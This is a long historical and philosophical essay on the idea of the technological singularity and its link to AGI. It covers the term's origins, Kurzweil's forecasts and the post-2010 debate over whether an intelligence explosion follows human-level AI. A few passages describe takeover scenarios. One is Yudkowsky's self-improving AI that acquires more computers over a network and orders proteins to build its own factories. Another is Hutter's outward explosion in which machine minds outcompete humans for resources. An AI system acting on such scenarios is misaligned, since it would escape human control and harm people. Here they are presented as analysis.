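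Worley also distinguishes between expecting the singularity and working toward it, and only people who work toward it count as singularitarians. The FAQ is meant to recruit people who will help write the seed AI. He regards the singularity as inevitable but argues that the work still matters because people can affect how safe it is and how soon it comes. With every delay, he says, people die whom a superintelligence could have saved.

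Yudkowsky had at first expected a superintelligence to be benevolent because it was intelligent. He came to doubt this, and within about a year he had turned to the problem of "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals stay good for humans however much it improves itself. Goertzel, who knew him mostly online, recalls a feeling around the young institute that Yudkowsky might solve it "any day now". Some enthusiasts told Goertzel that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to do so.

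Over the following decade, Yudkowsky became more impressed by how hard the problem was and how easily people fool themselves, and he spent much of his time writing about rationality. In 2011 he still thought that a self-improving AI was the best means of securing a good future, and he still hoped to build one eventually. But before anyone switched one on, he now wanted a mathematical theory of how a system can rewrite itself and keep its goals.

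The Singularity Institute's later appeals for support also defined the trigger for an intelligence explosion more precisely than Worley had. The institute wrote that machines could recursively improve their own intelligence once they surpassed "our ability to design artificial intelligence". A machine could have that skill without being an AGI, so the explosion the institute described did not strictly depend on general intelligence.

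### How AGI got its name

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from outside the institute. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about the danger of a new arms race. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. This definition covers both the engineer-machine and a superintelligence, because he was mainly concerned with whether a country could run its arms factories without people.

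Gubrud expected change to be extremely fast. If factories could copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that started rearming two hours after its rival would be eight generations behind, a disadvantage of 256 to 1. But he wrote that war would probably break out "well before another technological plateau was reached". The dangerous period of rapid change he described would end in a plateau, and the danger did not depend on machines that improve themselves without limit.

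Few people noticed the phrase, and it was later invented again. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy everyone who worked on other kinds of AI. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found the alternatives worse. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

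Kurzweil called roughly the same thing "strong AI". Goertzel objected that the opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed silly to call Deep Blue weak. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim that John Searle had criticised, that a suitably programmed machine would really have a mind. "AGI" avoided both problems and recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that no real system is completely general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

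The new term names an ability and implies nothing about what follows, so a researcher could want to build an AGI and still think the singularity was nonsense. Most of the people who promoted the term did not dismiss the singularity, however. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel describes how he began building a research community in 2005 with Bruce Klein, whose main aim in life was human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI systems could solve the biological problems of ageing. Klein tried to raise money for Goertzel's research, found it hard, and decided that they should first make the subject respectable.

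Goertzel and Klein held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Attendance was free, so Klein paid for most of it himself. Goertzel says he realised there how many AI researchers privately hoped to build general intelligence but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations. A yearly conference followed from 2008. Goertzel was also vice chairman of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, the successor of the World Transhumanist Association, and an adviser to the Singularity Institute. In 2014 he published the book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*.

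The AGI community's organisers had a transhumanist outlook, but researchers could join the community without accepting their view of what AGI would do. Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about how to build an AGI, and they attracted people from established schools of AI, such as Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on Soar, a well-known model of human problem solving, and Selmer Bringsjord, who favoured formal logic. Their attendance does not show that they expected a singularity. In the surveys of experts that Bostrom cites, including one that Goertzel helped to run at the 2009 conference, most respondents expected human-level AGI within the century, but many also expected a considerable gap between that and radically superhuman machines.

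### Three schools

By 2007, Yudkowsky was annoyed that people mixed incompatible ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". In a short essay on the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought. Each has a core claim, which is fairly modest, and a strong claim, which goes much further:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past expect too little change | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
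| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind as intelligent as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to become smarter still | This feedback rapidly produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

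The third strong claim depends on each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains more than a hundred improvements. A small difference in how hard intelligence is to improve therefore determines whether there is an explosion. The comparison does not establish whether the real average is above or below one.

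Yudkowsky holds that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors should make progress much faster than the old curve. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out how these two strong claims conflict with each other, but the claim that the feedback will produce superintelligence and stop only near the limits of physics is a prediction about the period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

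The Event Horizon, in its strong form, is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it does. But a beginner who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge's replies in the 1998 debate show that he had already moved some way from claiming absolute unpredictability.

None of the core claims depends on AGI. The Accelerating Change school can point to the last five hundred years, when progress sped up without thinking machines, and it treats AI as one of the thresholds that the curve will cross. For the Event Horizon school, better brains would work as well as better computers. Even for the Intelligence Explosion school, Yudkowsky's first example is people who use brain implants to design better brain implants.

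The strong form of the Intelligence Explosion requires progress to run at the speed of transistors. People with implants would still do part of their thinking with neurons, which are far slower. Only minds that run entirely on computers could remove that limit, so the strong claim requires either AI or uploads. Of the six claims in the table, it comes closest to requiring AGI. It is also the one Yudkowsky defended, which helps to explain why his institute put artificial intelligence in its name.

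Yudkowsky complains that most other definitions of the singularity have no separate premises and conclusions. His example is an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, from which nothing follows. Defining the singularity as the creation of AGI has the same flaw.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil belongs to the first school. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues for a "law of accelerating returns" in both evolution and technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, as today's computers help engineers design tomorrow's, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts money. As the chip industry grows, it spends more on research and improves faster, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

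Kurzweil describes the exponential growth in computing power as the sum of S-shaped curves, one for each method of computing. Each method starts slowly, improves fast and then levels off, by which time its limits have pushed engineers to find another. He counts five methods so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to slow down by about 2020 and guessed that carbon nanotubes would be the sixth.

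He then reads dates off the curve. Some of the main forecasts in the 2005 book are:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A supercomputer has the computing capacity to emulate human intelligence |
| About 2020 | $1,000 buys the same capacity |
| Mid-2020s | Brain scanning has led to an effective model of human intelligence |
| 2029 | Computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation |
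| Early 2030s | Machines have more computing capacity than all living human brains |
| 2045 | The singularity |

Kurzweil bases the last date on a calculation of total computing capacity. He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy that much capacity. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computing in one year, it would buy a billion such machines and add a billion times the capacity of all present-day humans. He calls this a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

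Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines gradually, as implants take over more and more of their thinking, and he considers the resulting intelligence a continuation of human civilisation. He expects machines to have more computing power than humanity in the early 2030s, but he places the singularity later because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly. He sees AGI as a milestone on the way to the singularity. The AGI he predicts for 2029 could exist for years while most human minds remained much as they are.

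Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends heavily on how he defines the singularity. In his figures, $1,000 buys computing power equal to one human brain in 2020 and ten billion brains in 2045, which is a hundredfold increase every five years. At that rate, an AI that matched human thought in 2029 would run a hundred times faster by 2034 for the same money. That would be Vinge's "weak superhumanity", eleven years before Kurzweil's date. Anyone who defines the singularity as the arrival of the first superhuman mind could therefore accept all of Kurzweil's projections and still date it to the early 2030s.

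Goertzel, in his review of Bostrom, agrees with Kurzweil about a great deal but expects a shorter gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming singularity, "significantly less than 16 years". Yudkowsky's argument about 2099 gives a reason to expect this. On Kurzweil's schedule, large numbers of machines as able as human engineers could do the engineering from 2029, yet his curve continues on the same path. Kurzweil could answer that his law already includes the effect of better tools on progress. This is a fair answer for tools that assist engineers, but no past tools have replaced them, so the old curve can't show how large the effect of replacing them would be.

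*The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024) keeps the law of accelerating returns and both dates. Kurzweil still expects tiny machines in the bloodstream to connect the brain to external computers and, by 2045, to expand human intelligence millions of times over. The route to the first date had changed. In 2005 he thought the best way to build machine intelligence was to scan and understand the brain. By 2024 the leading systems were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and nobody had needed the detailed model of the brain that he had expected by the mid-2020s.

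### What the curves can carry

The most common objection to Kurzweil's curves is that exponential growth never lasts. The physicist Paul Davies made it in a review of the 2005 book, and the forecaster Theodore Modis gave it a mathematical form. Modis thinks that real growth follows the logistic function, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out at a ceiling. Let x be the quantity, r its initial growth rate and L the ceiling:

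dx/dt = rx(1 − x/L)

When a quantity growing along a logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate. A forecaster measuring it then would see an almost perfect exponential, although the quantity can grow only a hundredfold more. Modis says that a logistic curve can also rise only about a hundredfold after the "knee", where Kurzweil expects it to shoot upwards, but Kurzweil's forecast requires computing per dollar to increase by a factor of ten billion between 2020 and 2045.

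Kurzweil replies that his critics look at one S-curve when they should look at the whole series. Vacuum tubes reached a limit, but transistors continued the growth. He accepts that computing has a final limit but calculates that it lies trillions of times beyond what the singularity requires. He also thinks that people resist his forecasts because they intuitively extend the past in a straight line.

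The reply answers the claim that growth must stop when a particular technology stops improving, but it does not show that a new technology will always arrive in time. Solomonoff admitted in 1985 that he took this on faith. The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate. Kurzweil's factor of ten billion in 25 years means that computing per dollar doubles about every nine months. If it doubled every eighteen months, progress would still be exponential, but the same growth would take about fifty years and end around 2070.

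Kurzweil's argument is also weak in its step from computing power to intelligence. The neuroscientist David Linden accuses him of confusing the collection of data with insight. The cost of reading a genome has fallen exponentially, for example, but the understanding of genetics has grown much more slowly. Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone will not produce an AI, but his timetable still depends on researchers understanding intelligence by a certain date, and there is no exponential trend from which to predict when they will.

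Transhumanists make some of the same criticisms. The British futurist David Wood examines the extrapolation to 2045 in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles* (2022). He finds the extrapolation useful for drawing attention to the subject but gives four reasons not to use it for detailed forecasts. Transistors no longer shrink as fast as they did. Software advances in jumps that follow no simple curve. One breakthrough can lead to far more progress than anyone expected, as deep learning did around 2012. Technology also needs a stable society, which nobody can guarantee.

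Two of these four points could bring the date forward as easily as push it back. Wood therefore prefers to give probabilities for different dates, and thinks even those are hard to estimate. If a dozen conceptual breakthroughs are still missing, AGI may be far off, but a single idea might solve several of these problems at once. AGI might even emerge by accident from a combination of existing programs, before anyone understands how general intelligence works in the brain.

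### The Summits, DeepMind and a change of name

The different groups met at the Singularity Summits, public conferences that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006. Kurzweil helped start the conferences with the investor Peter Thiel, who also funded the institute. The speakers did not share one definition of the singularity, and talks on the subject could cover either Kurzweil's curves or Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion.

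The 2010 Summit had the largest practical consequences. Its speakers included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and Demis Hassabis. They founded DeepMind in London that year with Mustafa Suleyman to build general intelligence, and used the Summit to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The singularity movement thus helped an AGI company find money, but this does not show that DeepMind's research needed a belief in the singularity. The company described its purpose in terms of intelligence.

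In 2008, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, the best-known institution with "singularity" in its name. It held its first courses the next year at a NASA research centre in California. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that it would not have come together without six months of organising by Bruce Klein, one of the two people behind the first AGI workshop, and Klein's wife at the time, Susan Fonseca.

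The university's courses had little to do with AGI. Wood observes in the Transpolitica chapter that the university uses "singularity" for the sudden disruption of a business by a technology that improves exponentially, as digital photography disrupted film. A singularity in this sense can happen many times, in one industry after another, and does not require a machine that thinks. This usage keeps only part of what the Accelerating Change school means by the word.

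In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute. The institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". As part of the sale, it also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

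MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for choosing this name. It was easy to spell and pronounce, and it was vague, which the institute's market research had found to be an advantage. Researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's work can change. The name also suited the institute's move towards technical research, as it had already handed its teaching of rationality to a separate centre. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), which announced a new website a month later, described the move as a shift away from "movement-building".

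None of these reasons involved doubt about the singularity. MIRI's stated mission was still to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, the event Vinge had called the singularity, benefits society. MIRI's first reason for dropping the word was that another organisation was using it. Bostrom dropped it a year later because its meanings were confused. But researchers' dislike of a partisan name suggests that "singularity" had become a label for a movement, and critics have gone further and called the whole network an ideology.

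The institute kept its old assumptions after changing its name. Later in 2013, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Goertzel how to create an academic field for Friendly AI, as Goertzel had done for AGI. Muehlhauser had defined the problem as ensuring that "the first self-improving intelligent machines" would be and remain friendly to humans. Goertzel replied that this definition contained a great many assumptions. He proposed asking instead how the world could remain acceptable by human values as AI advances beyond the human level. This question would also allow approaches unrelated to self-improving machines.

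The two men agreed that machines would probably surpass human intelligence and that the consequences would be enormous. They disagreed about whether a field should take the intelligence explosion as its starting point. Goertzel had kept the AGI conferences open to rival theories, and he advised MIRI to do the same, preferably together with an organisation with a reputation for being more inclusive.

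### Wood's definition

Wood's book shows how a transhumanist put these pieces back together after the rise of deep learning. His definition of the singularity has four parts:

1. It is an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history.
2. AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans trigger it.
3. Once it starts, the change takes a relatively short time, at most perhaps a decade.
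4. Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

The first part is von Neumann's idea, and the other three closely match the three claims that Bostrom wanted people to keep separate in 1998. Wood requires all of them at once. An AI that surpassed every human but took thirty years to transform society would fail the third condition, and enhanced humans who rebuilt the world in five years would fail the second. Wood's definition allows only one kind of trigger, though he notes that Vinge was open to a wider set of routes and describes all four of them later in the chapter.

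That trigger is superintelligence, but Wood is less strict elsewhere. The chapter first describes the singularity as the anticipated creation of AGI, and the preface to Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* offers a "simple definition" of it as the emergence of AGI together with the resulting transformation of the human condition. The chapter's opening thus makes AGI the whole event, the preface makes it half of the event, and the four-part definition makes something beyond AGI the cause. These definitions agree only if AGI turns into superintelligence almost immediately. Wood clearly takes that possibility seriously, but he also asks whether people could put limits into an AGI to stop it from improving itself that far. If they could, there would be an AGI but no singularity under his four-part definition.

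The fourth condition causes another difficulty, because Bostrom had warned that people who believe nothing about the future can be known will stop trying to influence it. Wood thinks this uncertainty is a reason to act. He imagines a nuclear bomb connected to a random radioactive trigger. Nobody can say when it will explode, but everybody can see that it would be devastating and that somebody should disarm it now. He also borrows an older meaning of "singularity" from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "singular points" at which a tiny influence decides a large outcome, as with a rock balanced on a mountainside.

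The comparison with the bomb shows that an event can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another, which supports Wood's call for urgency. Maxwell's rock shows why an early push might matter a great deal, but a push helps only if whoever gives it has some idea which valley the rock will roll into. Wood recommends building concern for human welfare deep into an AGI before it becomes too powerful, which assumes that some outcomes are foreseeable enough to steer towards.

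Wood also redefined "singularitarian", the word with which the movement had begun. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 had asked singularitarians to work towards greater-than-human intelligence of any kind. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, notes that Kurzweil used the word without those principles in 2005. He applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for his or her own life. Two decades after Yudkowsky's principles, Wood's definition in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* rests on holding an integrated set of views about the possible emergence of AGI.

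## Does AGI lead to an intelligence explosion? The argument since 2010

For AGI to cause the singularity, machines as able as a person must lead to machines that are far more able. Good and Vinge asserted that this would happen, and Max More doubted it in 1998. Since 2010, philosophers and computer scientists have debated the claim premise by premise, mostly using Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

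### Nine meanings of one word

Bostrom had found at least three meanings of "singularity" in 1998. In 2010 Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine from the literature. The last column below marks which of them involve AI:

| Meaning | Proponents | Does it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | No |
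| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Gary Flake | No |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Usually, but enhanced brains would also do |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Usually, but enhanced brains would also do |
| Prediction horizon: nobody can foresee what comes next | Vernor Vinge | Only if superhuman AI is the obstacle |
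| Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Only if AI succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | No |
| Inflexion point: growth begins to slow down | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | No |
| Infinite progress in finite time | Few, if any | No |

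AI plays a part in four of the nine meanings of "singularity", though something else could take its place in each. None of the nine defines the singularity as the creation of AGI. Sandberg also regretted the word "singularity" because it led people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found more agreement. He thinks all careful accounts of a singularity in this century combine acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. But he also found that the term covers two very different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, and writers mostly discuss the danger. In the other, humans become superintelligent by merging with technology, and writers mostly discuss the end of disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people mixing up the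 two. Only the first scenario could start with AGI, while the second is closer to what transhumanists originally wanted.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit of 2009 and then wrote the first long treatment of the subject in a philosophy journal. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He defines three levels:

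- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war that wrecks the laboratories or a decision not to build the next machine.

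"AI" in this sense is AGI on the median-human definition, so the argument starts with AGI, as any causal link from AGI to the singularity must. It also allows for a slow transition, since Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. AGI in 2090 and superintelligence in 2140 would fit his argument, though that would not be a hard takeoff. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

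Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as the brain does. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. John Searle and others had objected that a machine might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only through behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

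The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible. If the first AGI comes from a method that is not, he expects the AGI to help people find one that is. The conclusion then follows almost by definition, so the whole dispute is about whether these methods are extendible.

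The computer scientist Toby Walsh disagrees with David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he doubts that people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI, because such algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no amount of tuning can overcome. He notes that recent advances in deep learning had come largely from more data and larger networks, and that systems that got better at recognising speech had not become any better at designing learning algorithms. Walsh accuses Chalmers of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

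This is a better objection to the third premise than to the second. People extended the method by using more data and larger networks, but the third premise requires the machine itself to make the improvements, which a speech recogniser can't do. The engineer-machine is different because AI research is one of the jobs it could learn.

Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point for runaway improvement, since it is one region on a long scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. Chalmers agrees that it need not be. A system far below the human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. Walsh's objection therefore weakens the idea that AGI is the trigger, but barely affects the case for an intelligence explosion.

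Superintelligence could even follow AGI closely without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg formalises a scenario that Yudkowsky suggested, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People pay little attention while it goes from an insect's level to a mouse's, because they are much more sensitive to differences near their own level. It then crosses the narrow human range in a few years and keeps going, which would look like a sudden leap even though the rate of progress had not changed.

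### Ten per cent at a time

Chalmers's third premise contains Good's runaway. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin, and it and each successor can build a system better by the same margin, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers still defended the argument in his reply to 26 commentaries on his article. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes him as calling the proportionality thesis "the key issue".

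A calculation shows why. Suppose that the first machine in the series improves on its maker by 10%. The table gives the level reached, as a multiple of the starting level, under four assumptions about later gains:

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |
| Each gain nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% ...) | 1.9 | 2.6 | levels off near 2.7 |
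| 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3% ...) | 1.3 | 1.6 | no limit, but more than 600 generations to double |
| Each gain half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | levels off near 1.21 |

Chalmers suggests that a hundred times human intelligence might count as superintelligence. With steady gains, the series reaches that level in 49 generations. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, it never reaches even three times human intelligence. Chalmers points out that the thesis does not have to hold for ever. It does have to hold for dozens of generations, though, and a small shortfall in each one is enough to prevent an explosion.

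Chalmers supports it only briefly, noting that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in his ability to design things, yet Turing helped to design a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that large returns continue over many generations. He also notes that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

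Both objections are fair. Thorstad also points out that the thesis is about machines that design better designers, and Turing's machines could not design anything, which weakens the case further.

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that larger brains did not become drastically harder to produce as they grew, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is evidence that evolution met no barrier just below the human level, but it is not direct evidence about AI designing smarter AI, because these species arose by natural selection and none designed the next.

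### Harder problems

Walsh and Thorstad both think the gains will shrink. In Walsh's experience, AI researchers find easy improvements early and then struggle. A system might keep improving itself forever and still never double its intelligence, if each gain is half the size of the last. He also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance.

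Thorstad adds figures from other fields. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch are caught first.

Yudkowsky responds to such comparisons by arguing that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, so the history of human research cannot show what would happen if they could. Thorstad replies that better researchers still draw on the same supply of ideas. They find the remaining ideas sooner, but they also run out of easy ones sooner. This is right, but it leaves open whether researchers who can improve themselves would do so faster than ideas become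 harder to find. Hanson's 1998 argument centered on the same question, and figures about human researchers cannot settle it.

Thorstad's other main objection is about the burden of proof. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. But he considers the claim that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent so improbable at the outset that it needs very strong evidence. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years.

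Anyone who predicts a takeoff within days has to show that growth will be faster than almost anything on record. Chalmers has to show much less, because intelligence that doubled every five years would grow a hundredfold in 33 years, which counts as "soon after" by his definition. That is still an ambitious forecast, but many technologies have improved at such a rate for decades.

Thorstad's most specific objection is to Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence, dI/dt = O/R, where O is effort and R is resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposed that constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every eighteen months, which would mean that R falls in proportion to 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant and that intelligence did not grow as fast as hardware.

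The rise in effort has only a modest effect on this argument. From 1971 to 2014, effort rose eighteen-fold, while chip capacity, doubling every two years, rose about three-million-fold. If capacity were the same as intelligence, R would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. Once machines supplied the effort, the growth rate would be proportional to I^1.8 instead of I², and intelligence would still reach infinity at a finite date.

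The gap between hardware and intelligence is a much more serious problem for Bostrom's argument. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rose by only a constant amount each year while the effort multiplied, then R increased, and the same equation gives slower-than-exponential growth. Whether the history of chips supports an explosion therefore depends on how we measure intelligence.

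### How long a generation takes

Fifty generations of machines could take fifty years or an afternoon, so Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones. He says that either could happen without the other. In his most extreme example, each machine takes two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years of outside time, as in Yudkowsky's earlier argument from ever shorter doublings. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the series before that point.

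Yudkowsky had already compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, and he uses the first reactor to show how much delays matter. In Chicago in December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's uranium pile led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came later, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

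An AI that rewrites its own software or gains access to more computers over a network is like the faster reaction, while one that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is like the slower one. Yudkowsky expects that the first machine to achieve sustained returns will be the fast kind. He supposes that by the time it runs out of quick improvements, it will be clever enough to order custom proteins from laboratories by email and build its own molecular factories. This is the least supported part of his scenario, because it assumes that the quick improvements will last until the machine can solve a hard problem in another science.

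Thorstad thinks some part of the process will always be slow. Somebody has to mine materials, build plants and generate power. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This rules out reaching infinity in four years, but not a great upheaval, since research at ten times its old speed would make a century of progress in a decade.

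Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis, argues that possibly nobody, inside or outside, would ever observe an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he imagines a society of uploads or other software minds. If faster computers speed up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society might. People outside could record events and replay them slowly for a while, but eventually they would see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it.

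People outside an intelligence explosion might well observe its consequences. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. In the outward case, people outside would soon be competing for resources with minds far faster than theirs, and would probably lose. The inward case matters more for the meaning of "singularity", because a sealed building full of minds that became superintelligent and ignored everyone else would contain an intelligence explosion while human life outside went on as before.

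Hutter also doubts that people could keep up by linking their brains to computers. The biological part of such a mind cannot grow without limit, so the artificial part would come to dominate until the brain was unnecessary. He calls this "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world". Chalmers similarly thinks that enhancing biological brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion. If they are right, a singularity that began with intelligence amplification would still come to depend on artificial minds.

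### Whether intelligence has one scale

Figures such as "117 times the starting level" make sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Müller objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat it as a single scale on which every agent can be placed, though neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. A chess program and a nurse have different abilities, and it isn't obvious that one must be more intelligent than the other. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) after hearing Chalmers speak. He wrote that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in his article, but he still assumes that intelligence can be compared.

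Even with a single scale, whether intelligence can explode depends on which scale is used. Hutter discusses a formal measure that runs from zero to one and averages an agent's performance over all the problems it might meet. Nothing can score above one, so on this scale intelligence can't explode. But he also shows that rescaling removes this limit, since 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as a program's score t climbs towards 1, although the program is the same. Chalmers concedes that there will almost certainly be some rescaled measure on which his argument fails, and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions.

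One of Thorstad's best pieces of evidence depends on how progress is measured. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The gains in chess and Go are measured on the logarithmic Elo scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The other examples don't use Elo, but each also involves a choice of scale.

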